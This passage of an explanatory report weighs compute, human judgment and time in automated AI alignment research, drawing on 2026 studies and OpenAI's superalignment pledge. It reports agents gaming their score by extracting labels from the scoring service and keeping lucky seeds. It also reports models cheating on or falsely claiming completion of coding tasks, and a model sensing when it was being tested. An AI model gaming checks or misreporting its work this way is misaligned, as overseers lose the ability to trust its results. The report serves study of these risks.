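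Nobody would need to read everything that automated researchers write, since most of it would be intermediate reasoning, and a manager doesn't follow an employee's every thought. But people would then depend on summaries written by AI, and would need to know that the summaries left out nothing important. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully once the first few rounds of work have held up. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitors flag.

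### Which research people can check

Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

The easiest kind is "number go up", where success means improving a clear measurement. An alignment researcher might try to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on coding tests. An AI can run thousands of attempts, and the score will show which worked, provided the measurement is good.

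The next group is "normal science", which includes experiments and mathematics. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid the cheating without removing it. Researchers can't settle what such a result means with a single score, but others can repeat the experiment, propose another explanation and test it. Carlsmith includes formal proof in this group because people have long been good at agreeing on whether a proof is correct.

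A proof about AI safety is only as useful as its definitions. Carlsmith counts an attempt to define when a model can be defended against backdoors (hidden behaviors that a planted trigger sets off) as conceptual research, the hardest kind to check. A computer could verify a theorem that used the definition, but not whether the definition covered the attacks that matter.

In conceptual research, people have to judge ideas by thinking and arguing, before any experiment or proof can test them. Carlsmith's examples include Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for worrying about alignment, and safety cases (arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use). Einstein's theory of relativity would not count, despite its new concepts, because scientists could test it with mathematics and experiments. People have a much weaker record in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where experts go on disagreeing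 for decades, than in fields with such tests.

Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is good. A developer that wanted its AI to match the best human experts would first have to decide whose opinion to use in identifying those experts.

A large reserve could therefore support a lot of measurable and experimental work while making little progress on conceptual questions. How much that matters depends on how many of those questions need answers. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require major advances that nobody can test.

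### Errors that survive review

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give the most detailed argument that automated research could mislead the people who rely on it. They argue that AI agents could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model even without deliberately doing poor work, as a misaligned agent might.

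One proposal is a chain in which each generation of AI helps establish that the next is safe. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal ("scheming"). Producing that estimate requires at least two judgments that people make badly.

Interpreting measurements takes judgment. Researchers cannot put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model.

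The other is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a model isn't scheming but rest on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose that a company starts out at 50-50, and that each paper reports a result twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that after all ten papers there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing. The chance of scheming is then

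0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

or about fifty times as high. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%. Compute would help only if the company used it to test the theory or to find evidence that didn't depend on it.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make them harder to catch, for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
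- AI makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate people.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

The problem could grow once agents both design the measurements and try to improve them. A flaw in one measurement would then affect every later project that used it.

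Most sciences survive errors like these because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon the idea. A developer that deploys a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment may not get the chance to correct its error.

The evidence for this argument is weaker than the argument itself. Bowkis and colleagues cite false but convincing mathematical proofs, and tests in which two models from the first half of 2026 faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished 29% of the time. These figures show that models will misreport their work under pressure, but not that reviewers would be fooled. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy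 to catch. Their conclusion also depends on reviewers missing more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans, which this evidence doesn't measure.

Successful experiments with automated researchers do not yet refute the argument that judgment and time are scarcer than compute. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

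### Why capability research may gain more

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, largely because capability is easier to score. When SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, came out in 2024, the best models solved around 20% of it. By early 2026, several solved more than 85%. A high score is harder for a model to fake than good intentions, and developers can train directly on such tasks. Alignment researchers have few comparable tests for whether a model is honest or would accept correction.

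The tests they have are becoming harder to trust because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which about 1% of transcripts included a mention by the model that it might be taking a test, while probes of its internal activity detected signs of such awareness in 29%. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An automated alignment researcher that tried to improve models' test scores might therefore produce models that behave well only during tests.

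Lermen doesn't estimate how far ahead capability research would get. The rise in SWE-bench scores is weak evidence about automation because people did much of the work behind it, but it does show how quickly a field can progress when it has a clear target. Wehner's forecast supports the same conclusion, with feedback as the main reason.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that AI companies need to solve similar problems for commercial reasons. An agent that cheats on its tests is a nuisance in capability research too, so developers will put a lot of effort into stopping it. Fields such as biology also need AI that people can trust on questions where answers can't be simply scored. But the solutions may come too late if companies automate AI research first and turn to biology afterwards. The stakes also differ, because a capability team can try again after a failed training run, which may not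 be possible after a false safety case.

### Data, integration work and calendar time

An AI capable of excellent alignment research might still not do it for a particular company in time. Carlsmith lists several practical obstacles, including too little compute. Another is a shortage of good examples and expert graders, which Carlsmith thinks could be hard to get around. A company with more chips can generate more practice problems, but it still needs experts who can tell which answers are good.

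Developers also have to do what Carlsmith calls "shlep", the tedious work of fitting an AI to a particular job. They have to connect the agents to the right tools, build interfaces for following their work, and fix whatever goes wrong when training them for the job. Companies usually do this for products they can sell. Building the tools early, as Wehner suggests, would get some of this work done in advance.

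Calendar time may be the hardest to replace. Lermen cites estimates that the compute available to AI developers doubles every 7 months and that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months. Together, these trends double "effective compute" every 3.7 months, since 1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7. If AI also begins to speed up AI research, developers could have very little time between AI that roughly matches human researchers and AI that far surpasses them. They would need to have any lessons about the first ready to use before they trained the second.

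Some research has to happen in order because each idea depends on the one before. The post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of such research, which adding researchers in parallel could not speed up. To fit that into the 18 months of Gan's model, each step would have to go about 7 to 20 times as fast. AI that thinks faster than people might manage this for some steps, but a bigger reserve mostly lets more copies run, and each would still have to wait for the results of earlier steps. Nobody knows whether alignment needs such a long chain of ideas. If it does, a company would gain more from an extra year than from an extra fifth of its chips.

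### Slowing down

Some people therefore conclude that slowing capability research matters more than allocating compute. However a company divides its chips, each added month gives reviewers more time to read and argue, and researchers more time to study existing models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed a slowdown in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls thinking that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. Studying alignment in the weak models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend it on alignment.

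The September essay committed Anthropic to one step, giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law to slow it. The law would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

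Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training its next generation of models, to better protect the models from theft and improve their alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads.

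None of these steps reserves a share of compute for safety. Anthropic has said it would expect its compute allocation to change if developers coordinated on pacing, but it did not promise a particular change. A company that thought judgment was the scarcer input would move people before compute. But moving people first may also be cheaper for a company whose customers want more compute than it has.

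Another of Anthropic's steps is similar to a reserve. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it during that time (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Wehner proposed a similar period of early access lasting a month. Under both plans, capability researchers keep their usual chips.

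Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short and wants Anthropic to stop. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain, though the real delay would be shorter because research with older models would continue.

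A company acting alone might not be able to wait that long. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, too short for a single ten-week project. Amodei himself estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions a more basic assumption that Amodei relies on, that excellent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks even the best practice at Anthropic falls far short.

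### What compute could still buy

People can check AI research by splitting a hard question into parts that are easier to judge, or by having two AIs argue opposite sides and deciding which is right. Methods like these, called scalable oversight, use compute to extend human judgment. Carlsmith doubts that they could help a crowd of untrained workers judge new work in string theory. But people only need to evaluate AI that is as good as top human researchers, which is much easier than evaluating a superintelligence.

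Researchers can also test whether AI help works. They could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and count how many more of the errors people find with AI assistance. These experiments are themselves alignment research that is fairly easy to check, and AI researchers could run many of them.

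Carlsmith's main answer to the evaluation problem is that automated experiments can improve the methods people later use to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers can train an AI on easy problems and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones that they can still grade. If it repeatedly does, they have some reason to trust it on problems slightly too hard for them to grade. They can also study a model's internals for signs that it is trying to mislead them. They have an advantage over biologists and psychologists because they can inspect and alter everything inside the models they study and repeat most experiments at computer speed.

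Bowkis and colleagues accept that both approaches could help but doubt that either is ready. An AI that has learned to predict the results of honesty tests is only as good at judging honesty as the tests are. Splitting up a safety assessment still leaves parts on which experts disagree, and researchers have no good way to combine the parts when their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues want more research on both problems. Their suggestions include having agents reduce a huge body of research to a few new studies from which a reader could predict the rest, so that people would have less to check, and having one team of agents hide errors in a set of papers while people and other agents try to find them. Both would take compute, so their argument is compatible with a reserve that is used first to improve checking.

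The choice between time and compute also depends on how many findings people can properly check. Suppose a small reserve produces 200 findings a month and a large one 800, and people can properly check 300 a month. The table shows how many checked findings a company would have after one year, and after two if it slowed capability research enough to gain another year. In the second row, AI assistance raises the number people can check to 1,000 a month.

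| Findings people can check | Small reserve, 1 year | Small reserve, 2 years | Large reserve, 1 year | Large reserve, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 a month | 2,400 | 4,800 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| 1,000 a month | 2,400 | 4,800 | 9,600 | 19,200 |

When people can check only 300 findings a month, the extra year doubles the total number of checked findings, while the larger reserve increases it by only half. Once AI helps with checking, the larger reserve quadruples the total, and the extra year adds 9,600 checked findings with the large reserve, compared with 2,400 with the small one. Slowing down also has benefits that the table leaves out. For example, one of the AI Futures Project's options for slowing AI research would delay when AI becomes able to sabotage that research and align its successors to itself.

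## What AI-run alignment research has achieved so far

Experiments can settle part of the dispute over compute, judgment and time. A developer can give AI agents an alignment problem and some chips, then measure what they find and what it costs. Anthropic published two such studies in 2026. In both, the agents beat the human researchers Anthropic compared them with, but they had a score to improve. Agents that another group set to work on open questions did much worse.

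### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

In the first study, the April project on weak supervisors, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a small-scale version of the problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A weak model reads pairs of chatbot answers and labels the one it thinks people would prefer. A model eight times as large then learns from those labels, some of which are wrong. The agents had to find a training method that made the larger model more accurate than the weak one.

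Their score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

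The agents put in 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days would have put in 112. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, the people's time would have cost about $17,000, close to the $18,000 for the agents. But the people only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also check their score on the test questions as often as they liked, so part of their lead may come from keeping whichever version happened to score best.

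According to Anthropic, the $18,000 paid for tokens and model training. The figure therefore excludes the pay of the people who set up the problem. They chose the task and the metric, worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data, and gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. Nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. But in development runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance that made them follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas.

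The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could label answers without the weak teacher. On coding problems, they ran the code. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring service by changing their answer to one question and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

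The researchers ran the main experiment on chat data because it was the hardest to game, then tried the agents' methods on the other two datasets. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026). The coding result was still double the human result. A second method worked on math but failed on coding because it relied on the larger model's untrained judgment, which was much weaker for code.

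### Fixing ten kinds of misbehavior

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), is closer to the everyday work of correcting a model's behavior. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, one kind at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading).

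Each team worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and share the score with its teammates. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and another Claude read their code to enforce these rules.

The study measures success as safety headroom closed:

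headroom closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that gives honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterward has closed half its headroom, the gap to a perfect score. Each kind of misbehavior had three to five benchmarks, and a team's overall score was the geometric mean across them. This penalizes uneven progress, and a method that makes no progress on even one benchmark scores zero overall. Closing 64% of the headroom on one benchmark and 4% on another gives 16%, while an ordinary average would give 34%.

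The agents improved all ten behaviors, and in each case the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But they didn't fully solve the problems. On sycophancy, for example, the best method closed 26% of the headroom. The methods carried over to new benchmarks only because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and made the model worse on a third.

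Some of the safety gains came with losses in other abilities. The study's capability check required that a method cause no statistically clear drop in math, general knowledge or instruction-following. The check had so few test questions that a model could lose around 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The later version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes general capability as "largely" preserved, which is about right.

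For comparison with the agents, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience, had written a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people never saw a score or had a chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the overall score and passed the capability check. That probably reflects how badly untested first drafts do in machine learning more than any lack of skill.

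Human ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. Assigned directions had helped a great deal in the first study, but those were broad and different for each agent, whereas most of the later runs gave a whole team one specific proposal. Chen and colleagues also tried giving five agents five different human ideas. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the results were no better. The later agents also shared a survey of the research literature, which may have supplied what the human ideas would have added.

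A model can learn to do well on benchmarks without behaving better elsewhere, so the researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents scenarios meant to provoke misbehavior and talks with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 (safest) to 10. Training with the agents' best methods cut the rating from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the original model had two billion parameters, so even the larger one, at 4.5 times that size, was tiny by the standards of frontier developers.

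Cheating was less of a problem than in the first study. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and in most of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Results on production-scale models

A developer needs methods that work on the models it releases, and the two studies had different results on this. Wen and colleagues applied one of their agents' better ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The idea uses the strong model's own preferences between two answers to correct the weak teacher's mistakes, and those preferences were too faint to use. Wen and colleagues suspect that they questioned the model badly,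 because they had it pick A or B without reasoning first. They also tested an idea that had scored 0.78 on the original task rather than the one that scored 0.97, so the trial is weak evidence against the agents' best work.

Chen and colleagues had the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, work directly on improving a large model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This model was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That set contained about 2,400 examples, hundreds of times fewer than some published training recipes use.

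This experiment comes closer than the others to the purpose of a reserve, which is to use today's AI to align its successor. But the agent was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that measured its success. That audit covered only ten failures, and Anthropic's full training has to prevent many others. The agent could also only write training data, not change how the model was trained.

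### What an hour of agent work costs

The estimate that 6% of Anthropic's research compute could pay for 21,000 AI researchers used the first study's price of $22.50 an hour. The second study suggests how much that price depends on the experiments. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding chips for experiments. Their main runs used one chip per agent, of a type slightly newer than the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI designs experiments, counts $2.50 an hour for an H100. At that price, an agent-hour would cost about $6.50, and a full 48-hour run by a team of five about $1,600.

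Chen and colleagues also ran two projects, each a week long, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, giving each of twelve agents eight H100s. At the same prices, the chips cost $24 an hour per agent, or about $48,000 for all twelve agents for the week, excluding the chips used to score the results. Running the agents accounts for about 60% of the cost of the small experiments and a sixth of the cost of the large ones. METR similarly found that in capability research, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of its agents' runs.

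Knowing only the price of running agents would therefore do little to help a developer plan a reserve. The developer would also need to know how large the experiments have to be, and Anthropic has not published the cost of the work on Opus 4.8.

### What more compute adds

A developer could measure the returns to compute directly by giving agents the same alignment problem with several budgets and plotting the quality of their results against budget. No group appears to have published such a curve. The nearest substitute is data on how scores rose over time within a single run.

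In the second study's main runs, agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. The score for the week-long projects is roughly the percentage of possible improvement achieved on ten kinds of misbehavior, with a deduction for each kind that does not improve. The costs below use the estimate of $24 an hour.

| Time into the run | Estimated cost | Score on the 32-billion model | Score on the 72-billion model |
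|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $600 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | $6,900 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | $21,000 | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | $48,000 | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the smaller model, the score rose by only a quarter when the agents used seven times as much compute as on the first day. On the larger model, the score nearly doubled between the first and third days, but the next 112 submissions did not improve it. Two runs are too few to establish a general rule, but neither supports the idea that progress on a single problem rises in proportion to the compute used.

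The score may have stalled because the agents ran into a conflict between safety and helpfulness, which more compute might not resolve. The agents found methods that scored much higher, up to 48.0 on the smaller model, but Chen and colleagues rejected them because the resulting models refused too many harmless requests. Nearly all the rejected submissions on the smaller model failed for this reason.

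Past a certain point, higher benchmark scores also did little to make the models safer in audits. For deception, an average method from the agents' leaderboard earned a Petri rating of 5.4, about the same as the best method's 5.7. For prompt injection, an average method improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points, and the best method by 6.6. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each failure and leave open whether the gains really level off.

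Adding agents is another way to use compute, but there is even less evidence on it. The nine undirected agents in the first study show how easily agents on a team can duplicate each other's work. In the second study, agents that could not read each other's results closed 17% of the headroom on sycophancy, compared with 23% for agents that could. However, each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than this six-point difference. In software engineering, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams outperformed single agents but had a substantially higher inference cost.

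Capability research has a proper curve of progress against spending. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need very roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each further 1% of improvement. The agents beat that rate at first, then ran out of easy gains. People became the better investment above a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly leveled off in the low thousands of dollars per run. METR thinks its agents wasted a lot of chip time, but doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the largest speedup they found.

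If alignment research follows the same pattern, a developer should spread a large reserve over many problems rather than a few. A 6% share might be worth $244 million in a quarter, which would pay for about 5,000 of the week-long projects, but few people could name that many alignment problems whose results can be scored reliably. Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them.

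Extra compute may keep helping for longer when the task is to search a model for a known kind of misbehavior. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, found that auditing agents could provoke rarer misbehavior when they had more compute, and that letting them learn from earlier attempts cut the compute needed for the hardest case by a factor of 2.2. If attempts are independent and one in a hundred succeeds, an auditor needs about 160 attempts for an 80% chance of at least one success, compared with about 1,600 if one in a thousand succeeds.

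Better models also use compute more efficiently. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI systems and human experts eight research tasks, including one on making models resist adversarial prompts, with 40 hours on one H100 for each task. The AI or expert designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, though the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. This multiplier has doubled about every three months for the best models since December 2025. Their final results, regardless of compute used, have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

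More thinking between experiments may help too. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer while each experiment ran. It used chips 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53%. The uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes no gain. The extra thinking would be worthwhile only if experiments cost much more than running the agent, as they did in the week-long projects.

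### Research without a score

Much of alignment research starts from a question for which nobody has a metric. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of agents on such questions. The team took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for chips. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles a model's training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

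Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. They then dropped the most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and built their papers around negative results. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

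Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see how much was left and their instructions encouraged them to use it. This is the most telling detail for a compute reserve. A larger budget would have made no difference to these agents because they did not know how to use the one they had.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. Still, in the work on personas, the agent found that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a result the original authors thought potentially interesting. Newer agents may also do better, since Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, compared with 0.84 for Opus 4.8.

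Jaffe and Sherburn tested more directly how much it helps an AI to see its score. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method and the practice data from the AI. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the human experts in the comparison could see their scores. The agents usually responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 did this better than the older model, often by finding public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test.

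None of the 540 final submissions by AI systems contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the lack of novelty may reflect the tasks and the time limit as much as the models.

Other groups report similar problems on a smaller scale. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, agents using 2025 models attempted four research ideas, including one in AI safety, and failed at three. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes more recent work by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. Four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The team has tried using scores, surveying researchers and reading transcripts, but still finds it hard to judge the quality of the runs.

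Public evidence from other frontier developers is mostly about research in general. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

### What nobody has tested yet

The successful experiments cover alignment work where people can name a problem in advance and score a solution within hours. Examples include reducing a known misbehavior, using imperfect labels to get accurate answers from a model, and searching for behavior that someone has already described. The experiments do not test whether agents can develop alignment theory, explain what is happening inside a model, or judge whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers are more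 likely to miss an agent's errors in that kind of work.

Some measurable problems also remain untested. Agents cannot raise a benchmark score for a failure that nobody has noticed, and some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Testing each fix for such a failure would take days instead of half an hour, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if agents did all the work. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements last through the further training on other tasks that a developer would normally do before releasing a model.

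Even in the weak-supervisor task, the researchers knew which chatbot answers people preferred, so they could calculate the PGR and tell the agents which methods worked. People supervising an AI on questions beyond their understanding would have no correct labels, so they would have to choose a method without knowing its PGR.

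## Whether a promised share would survive a race

Only one frontier developer has publicly promised a large share of its compute to alignment research. People familiar with that effort say it never received most of the compute.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI much smarter than people. The new Superalignment team was the company's main research bet, but OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safe.

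OpenAI's promise didn't specify how much compute the team would get each year. A source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said nobody ever told the team how to calculate it. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The table shows what each reading would have given the team if the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year.

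| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The team lasted ten months. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given it 1% and dissolved it without falling behind schedule.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. The team had no reserved compute and drew on the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team and sat on the board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the one member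 with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The sixth person said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, the other leader, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. The accounts are good evidence that the company gave the team much less compute than it had led people to expect. But they don't show whether OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise, which allowed it to delay most of the compute until 2027.

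That summer, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety. According to NDTV (2024), OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise, which Altman then described as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". In its reply, OpenAI did not say how much it had allocated so far.

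The original announcement supports OpenAI on one point, since the company did say it expected many teams to contribute. But Altman's version replaces superintelligence alignment with "safety efforts", which would include the work on current models that OpenAI had treated as separate in 2023. It also leaves out "secured to date", so a reader could easily take it to mean 20% of all the company's compute.

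The broader wording would make the promise much easier to meet. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new monitoring increased compute use by about a fifth (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring counts as a safety effort, the company could fill a large part of the promised share without doing any alignment research.

OpenAI's four-year pledge ends in July 2027 and covers only compute secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms with a small part of its current compute. It has said little about those terms lately. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes it a priority to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, but he names no share of compute.

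### What a broken promise has to cost

A company that considers only its own interests keeps a reserve when

P + B > V

V is the value to the company of using the reserved compute for capability research, B is the value to the company of using it for safety research instead, and P is the penalty for breaking the promise. If B is larger than V, the company would do the safety research without a promise. The promise therefore matters only when V is larger than B, and the company then has reason to keep it only if P is at least V − B.

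B is usually far below what the research is worth to the world, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this effect from two other reasons companies race: competition with rivals and the lower value companies place on the future.

As an invented example, suppose that before AI does much research, V is $1.0 billion a quarter, B is $0.7 billion and P is $0.5 billion. The company keeps its promise because B and P total $1.2 billion, which is more than V. Now suppose that automation triples what the same compute can do for capability research and doubles what it can do for safety research, which Wehner expects to be harder to automate. V rises to $3.0 billion and B to $1.4 billion, while P stays at $0.5 billion. B and P now total $1.9 billion, so the company gains $1.1 billion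 a quarter by breaking its promise.

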